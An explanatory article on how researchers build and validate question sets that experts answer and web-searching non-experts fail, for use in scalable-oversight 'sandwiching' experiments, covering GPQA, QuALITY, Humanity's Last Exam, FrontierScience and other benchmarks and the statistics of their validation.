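# Building question sets that experts can answer and non-experts with web access cannot

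## What are search-resistant question sets, and why does oversight research need them?

A search-resistant question set is a collection of questions that specialists answer correctly and that capable people from outside the field get wrong, even with web access and a stated amount of time. Such sets are often called "Google-proof". Most people who follow AI know them as exams for language models. Researchers also use them to study how to supervise those models, which is why it matters that non-experts get the questions wrong.

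Scalable oversight research studies methods for supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably judge the output unaided. Suppose a historian asks a language model which product a certain organic reaction gives, and the model names a compound and supplies a page of reasoning. She can see that the page is fluent and that its last line matches the answer, but she can't tell whether the chemistry is right, and an equally fluent page supporting the wrong compound would look the same to her. Candidate oversight methods include asking the model to defend each step, having a second model attack the answer, and looking up the reagents one by one. The historian is the overseer, the person (in some experiments a weaker model) who must judge an answer she could not have produced herself.

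### A model between a historian and a chemist

Sandwiching tests whether non-experts can get correct answers with a model's help. Suppose a historian has a method for getting correct chemistry answers from a model. Her trust in the model doesn't show that the method works, but a chemist knows the correct answers, so researchers can score hers against them. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between the historian's and the chemist's. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) took the design from a proposal that Ajeya Cotra made in 2021. In its strict form, the chemist stays out until the end, and the historian may not use even written material that experts have produced. Researchers hope to practise now, while chemists can still catch the mistakes, for a time when models outperform every available specialist.

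Researchers still use the arrangement. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) replaces the historian with a software user who describes a program in ordinary language and cannot reliably check what the model does with the description. It measures success by the gap between what the model achieves under non-expert and under expert supervision. Software requirements rarely have one correct version, so somebody has to judge the result. An exam question takes much less work to score, because the chemist only has to write down one answer in advance.

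That recorded answer is the answer key. In a multiple-choice question, the wrong options are called distractors, and they have to seem plausible to someone who doesn't know the chemistry. Two kinds of people can test the question before it goes into a set. An expert validator is a second chemist who answers it without seeing the key. A non-expert validator is a skilled person from another field, such as the historian, who tries to answer it with web access.

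For sandwiching, a set has to meet three conditions:

1. Experts answer the questions correctly.
2. Non-experts, working without the model, do not.
3. Somebody has recorded the true answers.

If other chemists cannot answer the question, or disagree about it, the researchers cannot tell whether the historian failed because her oversight method is poor or because the question has no settled answer. They also lose their upper reference point, the quality of judgement a competent supervisor would have reached.

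If the historian can find the answer alone, from school chemistry or a ten-minute search, she will also score well with the model and the oversight method, and the researchers will credit the method with a success she would have had anyway. Partial knowledge causes a problem that is harder to notice. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest, the pair will score higher than either would alone, even though nobody has evaluated any arguments.

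Without recorded answers, researchers can judge participants' answers only by their confidence, which is a poor substitute. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, access to a model raised participants' average confidence on one task from 54% to 80%. On the 84 questions where their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the vote was right 81% of the time. A wrong answer key is also a problem, because a historian who spots the model's mistake loses marks for it.

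### The 2022 experiment

The assistant in the experiment was a 52-billion-parameter chat model, far behind current systems. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited the ten participants, and five worked on each of two tasks. They answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without the model, web search or any other outside resource. Bowman and colleagues relaxed the full design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of live experts.

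One task used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Reading one of the stories ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Every question had four options, so guessing would yield 25%.

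| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit for participants |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model beat people alone and the model alone on both tasks. On MMLU, participants reported asking for definitions and single facts before asking for an answer. They also reported clearing the conversation and then putting each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question. On QuALITY, they reported asking for a quotation from the story and then checking it.

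Bowman and colleagues did not claim that this simple technique would be good enough for more capable systems, and they listed reasons for caution. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers never do. The team also excluded one participant per task. Working alone, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both above the model's best result. There was a case for excluding them, since they were not non-experts in the sense the design needs, but doing so also made it harder to observe cases where the model gives no help.

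*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, participants who ended with the right answer had taken fewer turns with the model (4.5 on average) than those who ended with the wrong one (5.6), and a replication dataset showed the same pattern. This is what one would expect if people answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. A rough calculation suggests that this strategy could produce the observed accuracy of 75.4%. If participants guess whenever they do not know, an unaided score of 57.2% means that they know about 43% of the answers. If they copy the model on the other 57%, and it is right 57.2% of the time, their total comes to about 76%. The calculation is generous, because it assumes that people recognise what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't. Still, the MMLU result could be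 explained without any skill at oversight. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the observed 76.8%, and *Confirmation bias* found no link there between the number of turns and accuracy.

They then ran their own version with questions on which prior knowledge would help less, in contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The 192 participants got 55% of the two-option questions right alone and 71% after talking to a model. The model had got 75% right when asked directly before the experiment, so participants would have done better to copy its answers. The studies also differed in other ways, and crowdworkers who spent about seven minutes per question may not have tried very hard. But the result fits the suspicion that the earlier gain on MMLU depended on a weak second condition.

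### Difficulty by circumstance

Neither task in the 2022 experiment was hard for the reason that chemistry is hard for a historian. MMLU mixes levels and subjects, so a participant's ignorance is a matter of luck: which questions come up, and who happens to be sitting there. Much of the difficulty also came from the rules. A person with a browser could look up a good part of what a practice exam tests, and future overseers will have browsers. Nor did the experiment check that experts succeed. The 90% in the table is a hypothesis about how a committee of experts would do, and Bowman and colleagues believed that they were the first to put MMLU questions to human participants at all. (Their pilots turned up recurring formatting errors, the most systematic of which the benchmark's maintainers then fixed.)

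The time limit on QuALITY has a different weakness, because a hurried reader lacks only time. She understands the language of the story and has the full text, so when the model offers a quotation, she can find the line and see whether it supports the answer. The historian facing a chemistry question has no such text. If the model quotes a rule about reaction mechanisms, she can perhaps confirm that the rule exists, but she still can't tell whether it applies to this molecule. A method that works by pointing a hurried reader to the right paragraph may be of no use to the historian.

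### From hurried readers to non-experts

*QuALITY* does contain a better idea than the five-minute limit. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that require an understanding of the whole text, so they tested each question on two groups of people to see which ones did.

In the first test, speed validation, five annotators read the question and its four options, then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for a keyword, and five more seconds to choose an answer. In the second test, three or five annotators read the passage without a time limit, answered, and said whether the question had a single best answer. The answer key was the majority vote of these untimed readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues discarded every question that had no majority answer or that most readers called ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620. A remaining question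 counted as hard if most of the timed annotators got it wrong. Half of the remaining questions (49.9%) were hard, and writers earned bonuses based on how many of their questions were.

A question counts as hard here because one group of people fails it while another group, under better conditions, succeeds. Pang and colleagues considered selecting questions that AI models failed, but rejected the idea. The best model they tested scored only 55.4%, so the writers would have learned little from its mistakes, and a writer can reason more easily about what another person would find difficult. To check separately that the second group succeeds, they gave a sample of 367 questions to three new readers who had no part in setting the answer key. The readers' majority vote matched the key on 93.5% of the questions.

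The procedure has two problems that recur in every later set. Five people who guess among four options will produce a correct majority about one time in ten, so some questions that nobody could answer at speed end up among the easy ones. Selecting questions that people get wrong also picks up flawed questions along with difficult ones. Individual readers rated hard questions as answerable and unambiguous 92.8% of the time, against 95.1% for easy questions. The new readers matched the answer key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Some of that second gap must come from real difficulty, since long texts are easy to misread, but the two percentages don't distinguish misreadings from errors in the key.

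The non-expert test makes the same two-group comparison as speed validation, but it replaces the hurried annotator with someone like the historian, whose lack of expertise must still hold her back after she searches the web. Recchia and colleagues faced this problem in a second study, in which 106 freelancers saw a model's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI tools. The law and surgery questions came from published study materials, so a plain search might have returned the answers. The researchers therefore reworded them and added irrelevant details, asked specialists to confirm that a clear correct answer remained, and checked that Google no longer led to the originals. Participants' final accuracy was 73% to 74%, again no better than the model's 75%, and their research made them more confident in the model's answers even when those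 answers were wrong.

Rewording a question protects it against someone who pastes it into a search box, but less against a patient reader who looks up the underlying rule. To resist that reader, the question has to be difficult from the start. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote for this purpose. Expert validators and non-expert validators with web access both tested the questions. The most used part, GPQA Diamond, is the 198 questions on which expert validators most consistently gave the answer in the key.

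Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is larger, with 2,500 questions. According to Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*, its development involved more than 1,000 subject-matter experts and $500,000 in prizes. Its organisers selected questions partly because AI models at the time failed them, a kind of filter that Pang and colleagues had rejected.

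## How is an expert question set written and validated?

GPQA's organisers paid specialists to write questions, then gave each question to two other specialists in the same field and three skilled people from other fields. David Rein, the GPQA paper's first author, describes the work in *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a blog post he wrote after Twitter users found a mistake in one of the questions.

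### The route of one question

Suppose the chemist from the sandwiching example writes a question for the set about the product of a reaction, with one correct answer and three distractors. She is unlikely to notice her own misconceptions, and no one else has reviewed the question yet. If she misremembers which part of the molecule reacts, she will write a clear, difficult question with the wrong answer marked as correct. She may also leave out a condition, such as the temperature, because it seems too obvious to mention.

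A second chemist, the first expert validator, tries to answer the question without seeing the key. If he arrives at the same product as the key, his answer is evidence that the question has one correct answer and that the key records it. If he doesn't, his comments may be more useful than his answer, because he can point out, for example, that the product depends on a temperature the question doesn't give. He will probably miss flaws that don't stop him from answering, because a specialist can fill in a missing condition out of the same habit that led the writer to omit it.

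The writer then revises the question once. She can fix only the faults that the validator noticed or that she noticed because of his wrong answer, and the new wording can introduce new faults.

Another chemist, the second expert validator, answers the revised question. The writer does not revise it again, so if the validator finds a fault, the organisers can only drop the question or keep it as it is. They use his answer mainly to decide whether to keep the question.

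Three non-expert validators also try the question with web access. Their failures are the evidence that the question is hard to answer by searching, but they are almost no evidence that the answer key is correct. If the key is wrong, all three will probably be marked wrong, including anyone who found the correct answer. An error in the key therefore makes a question more likely to pass the non-expert test, and only the two expert validations guard against this.

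The last step is selection. Rein uses the name "extended set" for all the questions the writers submitted. The main set has 448 questions. The organisers included a question in Diamond only if both expert validators gave the keyed answer, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), most of the non-expert validators also had to be wrong. Diamond questions are therefore hard for non-experts, but the expert condition also removes questions too hard for a competent specialist, so that paper is only partly right to call Diamond the hardest subset.

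If the organisers applied the expert condition literally, it can have the odd effect of excluding questions that revision improved. Suppose the first validator gives a different answer because the draft is ambiguous, and the writer then fixes the ambiguity. The revised question does not qualify for Diamond because the first validator made no mistake.

### The cost

GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting Rein's salary, and the experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein gives a rough breakdown of the paid time for one question:

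| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Writing | 30 |
| Two expert validations, 15 minutes each | 30 |
| Three non-expert validations, 20 minutes each | 60 |
| Total | 120 |

Two hours at that rate cost about $200, half of which goes to non-expert validators, who are not expected to succeed. Rein says the real figures differ a little from this breakdown. The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned them large bonuses.

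The $120,000 works out to about $606 for each of the 198 questions in Diamond. For comparison, Pang and colleagues spent $9.10 per question on QuALITY, whose validators only had to read English well.

One more expert validation per question would cost about $25 at GPQA's rates, or some $11,000 for the main set. Many research groups can afford that, but they also have to find the experts. Rein writes that the people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs already and are not looking for extra income, so organisers depend on their wish to contribute. Fifteen minutes is also a short time for a graduate-level problem that a colleague has deliberately made hard. Some validators will make mistakes, which makes every disagreement harder to interpret.

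### What expert agreement measures

Across all the questions that GPQA's organisers collected, expert validators gave the keyed answer 65% of the time. The organisers then read every response from the expert validators. In a quarter of the cases where validator and writer disagreed, the validator had said or described how he had gone wrong. Rein counts those cases as agreement:

- Disagreement: 100% − 65% = 35%
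- Acknowledged mistakes: one quarter of 35% ≈ 9%
- Adjusted agreement: 65% + 9% = 74%

Some of the remaining 26% of questions have wrong answer keys, are ambiguous, or have no correct answer. The rest are sound, but the validator answered wrongly and didn't acknowledge the mistake. He may have miscalculated, or he may not have known a fact that the writer knew, since two people in the same subfield can have learned different things. Rein therefore says that *up to* 26% of the questions contain mistakes.

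Some of the adjustment's nine percentage points could come from validators conceding to a wrong answer key. A validator can hardly explain his mistake until he has seen the official answer, and he may then give way too easily to a confident colleague who disagrees with him.

Later papers don't always reproduce these numbers accurately. *Sanity Checks* attributes the 74% to discounting questions that experts identified as flawed. In Rein's account, the discounted cases are mistakes by validators, which count in the question's favour. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives GPQA an expert baseline of 70%, which matches neither figure.

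An expert score of 65% or 74% is also a poor upper reference point for sandwiching, because problems with the questions cause part of the shortfall. The validators will score close to 100% on Diamond by construction, because the organisers used their answers to choose its questions. A fair expert score needs new experts who took no part in the selection, like QuALITY's new readers.

### False agreement

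A validator can also choose the keyed answer for the wrong reason. With four options, a random guess will match it a quarter of the time, and two errors in reasoning can cancel out. A misconception shared with the question's writer is more troubling. If both learned the same oversimplified rule, both will choose the same wrong answer, and the validation record will look the same as it would for a sound question.

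For this reason, Rein does not claim that every Diamond question is valid, even though all passed the expert test. He estimates that between 74% and 100% are. He suspects that false agreement is rare, but calls this an intuition. The only way he can think of to measure it is to have the writers and validators meet and compare their reasoning on each question.

A simple model shows how much depends on that guess. It assumes that 26% of the collected questions have errors in their answer keys, that validators match the key 65% of the time overall, and that two validators of the same question err independently. It ignores the route into Diamond through an acknowledged mistake. Under these assumptions, the share of bad questions that survive depends on how often a validator matches the key when the key is bad.

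| Validator matches a bad key | Validator matches a sound key (implied) | Bad questions left after two matches | After three matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (as by guessing) | 79% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 70% | 15% | 11% |
| 65% | 65% | 26% | 26% |

In the bottom row, validators match bad answer keys as often as sound ones, so selecting questions by agreement leaves the share of valid questions at 74%, the same as in the original pool and the lower end of Rein's range. In the top row, the selection removes nearly all the errors. Shared misconceptions move a set towards the bottom row, where the last column shows that extra validators help little. For example, a third chemist who learned the same wrong rule from the same textbook would be unlikely to catch the error.

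Even 74% is not a strict lower limit on the share of sound questions. Rein derived it from disagreements between writers and validators, so it counts a question as sound if they agreed on a wrong answer. More than 26% of the pool could be bad if there are many such questions, or far less if most of the unexplained disagreements were validators' mistakes.

Statistical audits offer some indirect evidence about whether the answer keys are correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions on which the pattern of models' answers casts doubt on the key, for instance because stronger models converge on a different option. It flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it analyzed (3.6%), compared with 4.6% of questions across all its benchmarks. This lower rate is mildly reassuring, but the paper treats all six keys as correct because non-experts could not reliably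 check them, and it notes that a good distractor would produce the same pattern. Such an audit also would not easily find a misconception that models and experts had learned from the same textbooks.

Specialists would have to decide about the six. Experts who re-examine suspicious questions often find real faults. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) flagged suspicious questions in nine benchmarks for expert review, and in the best case 84% of the flagged questions were problematic.

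### A flawed question that experts could answer

The question that set off the Twitter discussion came from quantum computing. Physicists describe the state of a quantum system with a matrix ρ. A noisy process, which they call a channel, turns it into a new state

E(ρ) = Σ A_k ρ A_k†,

where the matrices A_k are the channel's Kraus operators and † denotes the conjugate transpose. The operators have to satisfy the completeness condition, Σ A_k†A_k = I, which keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The question concerned the depolarizing channel, a standard model of noise that partly randomises a quantum bit. It listed Kraus operators and asked for the correct representation of E(ρ).

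One of the faults was the wording, which referred to the Kraus operators of a *state*, although only channels have them. Rein adds that the coefficient of the operator A_0 was wrong.

The first expert validator wrote that he had made a careless mistake and could have found the answer by checking which options met conditions such as completeness. He also said he liked the question a lot. His comment suggests that he first chose another option and then accepted the keyed answer. Counting such acknowledged mistakes as agreement raises the agreement rate from 65% to 74%. The second expert validator noticed the faulty wording and proposed a correct version, but the question had already had its only revision, so the error remained. After the release, a physicist told Rein that the keyed answer was still recognisable because it followed from completeness and the requirement that E(ρ) be linear in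 ρ.

Rein's correction also seems to contain a mistake. He replaces √(1 − 3p/4) with √(3/4 − 3p/4), where p measures the strength of the noise. In one common form of the channel, the other three operators have the coefficient √(p/4). The squares of the original coefficients then add up to (1 − 3p/4) + 3p/4 = 1, as completeness requires, but with Rein's replacement they add up to 3/4. In a second convention that physicists use, p is the total probability of an error and the coefficients are √(1 − p) and √(p/3). The original A_0 would be wrong if the answer options followed that convention. In either case, a specialist has to work out which channel the writer meant before saying what the error is.

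Experts are quite good at working out what a flawed question was meant to ask, so their agreement on an answer doesn't show that the question is correct as written. Such a flaw does little harm when ranking models, as long as the models can work out the intended meaning too. It can do more harm in a sandwiching experiment. Suppose the historian has a second model attack the first model's answer, and the second model correctly objects that states do not have Kraus operators. She cannot tell that the objection doesn't affect the answer. If she rejects the answer because of it, the researchers will record a failure of oversight even though the objection was valid.

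### Paying for difficulty and correctness together

Organisers want questions with correct answer keys that specialists can answer and non-experts cannot. They can see whether non-experts fail and whether specialists agree, but they can check the key only by asking more specialists, so they cannot pay for correctness directly. In practice, they pay for agreement among specialists and hope that the agreed answers are correct.

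QuALITY used a single bonus to reward questions that were answerable but hard to answer in a hurry. Its writers received $12.50 for a passage with ten questions, plus $1.20 for each question that passed the untimed readers' check and that most of the hurried readers got wrong. Pang and colleagues paid the bonus on 4.2 of every ten questions, which brought average earnings to $17.54 per passage. The writers also got detailed feedback between rounds, including which distractor the validators had found most tempting.

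If organisers don't reward difficulty, writers do best with easy questions, which take little time to write and have answers that validators will agree with. If organisers reward difficulty but not agreement, writers lose nothing when a question is obscure or its key is wrong, and non-experts are even less likely to match a wrong key than to solve a hard chemistry problem. Something like this may have happened with HLE, which offered prizes. Gabor reports that researchers at FutureHouse, a research organisation, found about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. HLE had two stages of review, so the prizes can't be the whole explanation, but reviewers have a harder job when writers can profit from mistakes.

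Validators need incentives too. A non-expert paid a flat fee can pick an option at random, and the question will then look search-resistant even though nobody tried to answer it. GPQA's large bonuses for correct answers guard against this. Pang and colleagues paid their hurried readers 20 cents for each correct answer and mixed in easy questions to check that they were trying. The readers got 83.8% of the easy questions right. Their accuracy on the real questions rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, so the same question could count as hard early in the project and easy later.

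Paying validators for agreement can discourage them from reporting faults. QuALITY's untimed readers earned $6.50 for a passage with 20 questions, plus 50 cents for each question on which both their answer and their judgment of its clarity matched the majority. The bonuses averaged $8.13, more than the base fee. A reader who was the only one to notice an ambiguity lost 50 cents by reporting it. An expert paid to match the answer key would have a similar reason to guess what the question writer had in mind, which can produce false agreement.

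Pang and colleagues had a partial safeguard. Their admission test for validators contained ten questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous, and applicants had to identify at least one of the two. One of the other eight later turned out to be unintentionally ambiguous. A project could also pay validators for any well-described fault, even if no one else reports it, but someone would then have to judge the descriptions, and in chemistry that would have to be another chemist.

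### Reviewers who see the answer

FrontierScience is a set of physics, chemistry and biology questions that OpenAI released in December 2025. For its Olympiad part, 42 former medallists and national team coaches from international science olympiads wrote short-answer problems. For the Research part, 45 scientists wrote open-ended tasks, each with a ten-point marking scheme. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) lists the four stages of the process as creation, review, resolution and revision.

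The reviewers read each question together with its answer and a worked solution. Every Olympiad problem had at least one reviewer, and every Research task had at least two. When writer and reviewer disagreed, they either reached a consensus or discarded the question. Experts then reviewed all the questions again and selected 100 of more than 500 Olympiad problems and 60 of more than 200 Research tasks for the public set. The rest were held back to detect leaks into training data.

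A reviewer who can see the solution can find a wrong step that still leads to the right option, which a GPQA validator's answer would never reveal. Such a reviewer would have had a good chance of catching the faulty wording in the Kraus question, and the writer could have fixed it after they discussed it. That discussion is also close to the conversation Rein wanted between writers and validators.

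Showing reviewers the solution makes their review less independent, because someone who has just followed a plausible solution is less likely to notice that the question allows another one. The reviewers also did not have to find the answers on their own, so their approval is weak evidence that other specialists could. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human baseline, and they did not test whether non-experts fail. They relied partly on OpenAI's own models to ensure difficulty, discarding or changing questions that the models answered well. FrontierScience therefore gives a sandwiching researcher no evidence for two of the conditions, that experts succeed on the questions and that non-experts do not.

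Blind validation would have been expensive for the Research tasks, which the writers designed to take at least three to five hours. At GPQA's hourly rate, one independent attempt would cost $300 to $500, compared with about $25 for a GPQA question, and one attempt at each of 200 draft tasks would cost $60,000 to $100,000. For short questions, organisers can combine blind validation with discussion more cheaply. The validator answers blind, and the organisers record the answer before the validator reads the solution and discusses it with the writer. GPQA's process included most of these steps, but the second validator's comments came too late for the writer to act on them.

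Some organisers avoid the problem by basing the answer key on something other than an expert's judgement. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,900 biology research tasks, many of which ask about a particular paper, patent or clinical trial. Reviewers can check the answers to these against the document, so two biologists with different knowledge should reach the same verdict. But the difficulty is largely in finding and reading the right source, which a patient non-expert with web access might manage. These tasks are therefore a poor match for the chemistry question, which the historian cannot judge even with every source open.

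A planted error provides another kind of anchor. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) pairs experiment designs from published machine-learning papers with copies in which a language model has introduced one methodological flaw. Test-takers pick the sounder design. The correct answer is known from the construction, provided that the edit really makes the experiment worse. People with graduate training in the field reviewed a sample, from which Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the 1,858 pairs are valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). That leaves roughly 260 bad pairs, and nobody knows which ones they are outside the sample. Still, the sample gives a measured error rate for the final set, whereas Rein had to rely on intuition to place Diamond within his range.

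## How do you show that skilled non-experts with web access fail?

A test can show that particular people failed to answer a question with particular tools, a set time limit and a set reward, but not that the question is impossible to answer by searching. Other people or a longer deadline might have produced a different result, so the label "search-resistant" means little without those details.

GPQA's non-expert validators answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, they were "highly skilled" and had unrestricted web access. They spent more than 35 minutes per question on average, with large bonuses for correct answers. Someone who knew about 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 34%.

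Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, mistakenly gives 65% and 34% as the expert and non-expert scores on Diamond. The 65% is the expert score on the whole pool of collected questions, and the 34% most likely describes that pool too. The 34% can't be Diamond's score because at most one of the three non-experts could be right on a Diamond question, which caps the recorded score at 33.3%.

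### People, tools, time and pay

GPQA budgeted the non-experts' time at the experts' rate of almost $100 an hour, which suggests that many of the non-experts were specialists in something else. A physicist who tries a chemistry question can follow the mathematics, read a journal article and recognise a bad source. These skills raise the non-expert score, so a low score is more impressive when the searchers have them. If the physicist fails, the historian from the sandwiching example will very probably fail too, but her failure would be little evidence that the physicist would fail.

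The organisers also have to decide who counts as a non-expert. A physicist may know a lot of physical chemistry, and a few such people can raise the score on questions that everyone else would get wrong. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models help novices with biology, ten people took the written tests. Most had studied subjects such as English, film or communications, and the researchers classed them as novices based on their own descriptions of their backgrounds. Yet after one question, a participant wrote that they had drawn on "my past wet lab work". People can also improve with practice, as QuALITY's hurried readers did over the course of that project, and someone who has already researched fifty chemistry questions is no longer quite a non-expert.

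Non-experts score higher when they have better tools. A validator will answer more questions with access to paywalled journals than with abstracts alone, and more still if allowed to ask a friend in the chemistry department. AI tools can have the same effect, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives access to them as a reason some of its human scores may be too high. Excluding AI tools takes care because search engines now show AI-written answers above the results. Zhang and colleagues had their web-only participants use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out.

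More time usually raises the score too, but an average of 35 minutes doesn't show how long each validator worked. They might all have spent about half an hour, or some might have given up after five minutes while others spent two hours, and giving up early makes a question look harder than it is.

Bonuses for correct answers raise non-experts' scores, because people on a flat fee can simply guess. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, similarly warns that human baselines can be artificially low when participants lack time, tools or incentives.

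A large bonus also gives validators a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid the participants in their written tests $28 an hour, mostly with no reward for performance, and argue that this left them little reason to consult a forbidden model. However, it also weakened the financial incentive to answer correctly. The researchers could log model use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. A project that pays GPQA-style bonuses needs to supervise validators more closely, for instance by having them work on site or record their screens.

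### What three attempts can show

Suppose the organisers keep a question if at most one of three non-experts answers it correctly. If each non-expert has the same chance *p* of being right, and their answers are independent, the question passes with probability

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)².

The first term is the chance that all three are wrong, and the second is the chance that exactly one is right.

| Non-experts' true accuracy on the question | All three wrong | At most one right (question kept) |
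|---|---|---|
| 25% (pure guessing) | 42% | 84% |
| 34% | 29% | 73% |
| 60% | 6% | 35% |
| 80% | 1% | 10% |

The rule produces errors in both directions. It discards 16% of the questions on which non-experts can only guess, because two of them happen to guess correctly. It also keeps 35% of the questions that non-experts solve 60% of the time, which are not search-resistant. Requiring all three to fail would cut that 35% to 6%, but it would also discard 58% of the questions on which non-experts can only guess, each of which has already cost about $200 to write and validate.

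Three non-expert attempts are weak evidence about any single question. A question that non-experts solve 63% of the time will still defeat three in a row about one time in twenty. If one of the three gets it right, the true accuracy could be as high as 86% by the same one-in-twenty standard. With ten attempts and a rule that at most four may be right, a question that non-experts can only guess at would pass 92% of the time, and one they solve 60% of the time would pass 17% of the time. But at GPQA's budgeted 20 minutes per attempt, ten attempts would cost about $333 per question, compared with $100 for three.

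The same attempts are much more informative about the whole set. Three attempts at each of the 448 questions in GPQA's main set would make 1,344 answers, enough to estimate an average near 34% to within about 2.5 percentage points if the answers were independent. The real margin is wider, since each validator presumably answered many questions and some validators are better than others, but it is still narrow enough to distinguish 34% from 60%.

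The average doesn't show how the difficulty is spread. Non-experts might have a 34% chance on every question, or they might have a 60% chance on about a quarter of the questions and guess on the rest, which also averages 34%. In the second pool, about 13% of the questions that pass the rule would be ones that non-experts usually solve. The organisers can get some idea of which pool they have by counting the questions that all three non-experts answered correctly. These should make up about 4% of the pool if every question is equally hard, about 7% if the pool is mixed, and about 13% if non-experts know 12% of the answers and guess the others.

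Selection also makes the validators' answers an unreliable measure of how hard the finished set is. In the mixed pool, the validators would have answered only 18% of the surviving questions correctly, which is worse than guessing, because the rule removed the questions on which they were lucky. New non-experts would score about 29% on the same questions. To learn how a historian will do on the set without a model, a researcher therefore has to test people whose answers played no part in choosing the questions.

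### A second test on virology questions

Such a fresh test exists for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed with the Center for AI Safety. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each had done at least one year of graduate-level research, and the average was almost six. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. After all stages, 322 questions remained.

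SecureBio's announcement calls the questions "Google-proof" but doesn't report how many non-experts tried each question, how long they had or how much they were paid. Readers therefore can't tell whether the non-expert test was stricter than GPQA's or much weaker.

Zhang and colleagues gave 60 of the questions to their novices. Those with web access and no AI had up to an hour and a half per question and averaged 5.1%. Experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes and could also use any resource except language models and colleagues, averaged 22.2%. On a companion test about human pathogens, the novices scored 10.4% and the experts 31.0%. The novices had at least three times as long as the experts, so a lack of time doesn't explain the gap. The selection effect described above can't explain it either, because these novices had no part in choosing the questions.

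The 5.1% is not directly comparable with GPQA's 34%. Each question in this test offers four to ten statements, and a participant has to pick out every true one, so someone who guesses will rarely get it right.

These questions are a problem for sandwiching because the experts scored low. They averaged only 22.1%, even though SecureBio had given each virologist questions from the areas that he or she had named as specialities. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post about the test, adds that they had internet access. Matching questions to specialities should raise the expert score and widen the gap to the non-experts, since a specialist in influenza may know little about growing some other virus. The images are not the main obstacle either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the full test has 279 questions and that experts scored 21.1% on those without images.

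SecureBio suggests that experts score low because each recorded answer is the consensus of a few virologists, which individual virologists reached less often than expected. The strict scoring must also account for part of the problem, because an expert who misjudges one statement out of eight gets no credit. Whatever the cause, the test is much better at ensuring that non-experts fail than that experts succeed, while the reverse is true of GPQA Diamond.

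### Hard to find or hard to understand

A non-expert can fail because he never finds the relevant page or because he finds it but cannot use it. Both failures lower the score by the same amount, but only the second is like the historian's problem with the chemistry question.

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI that tests how well AI agents can find facts on the web. *LakeQA* (2026) explains that the question writers started from a known fact and added conditions until that fact was the only possible answer. InfoQ (2025) reports that they also checked that the answer did not appear on the first page of results for five different Google searches. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions. The answers are short and, in the words of *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), "easy to verify".

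Experienced question writers had two hours for each of these questions and solved 29.2% of the 1,255 they attempted, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*.

*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a Korean set built on the same plan, includes a question about the title of the thirteenth poem in a certain poet's tenth published collection. The question identifies the poet only as the author of a work discussed in item 29 of a mock university entrance exam from June 2018. A solver has to find the exam, identify the poet, put the collections in order and then find a table of contents, which could take an afternoon. But if a model gave a Korean-speaking historian the title and links to the pages it used, she could check every step without knowing anything about Korean poetry.

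The historian may find the right review article for the chemistry question in her first search and still not understand it well enough to answer. One web-only participant in the study by Zhang and colleagues found relevant resources for a question on human pathogens, but said they were "far too complex for me to understand". This is a single remark, and the study doesn't show how often this happened.

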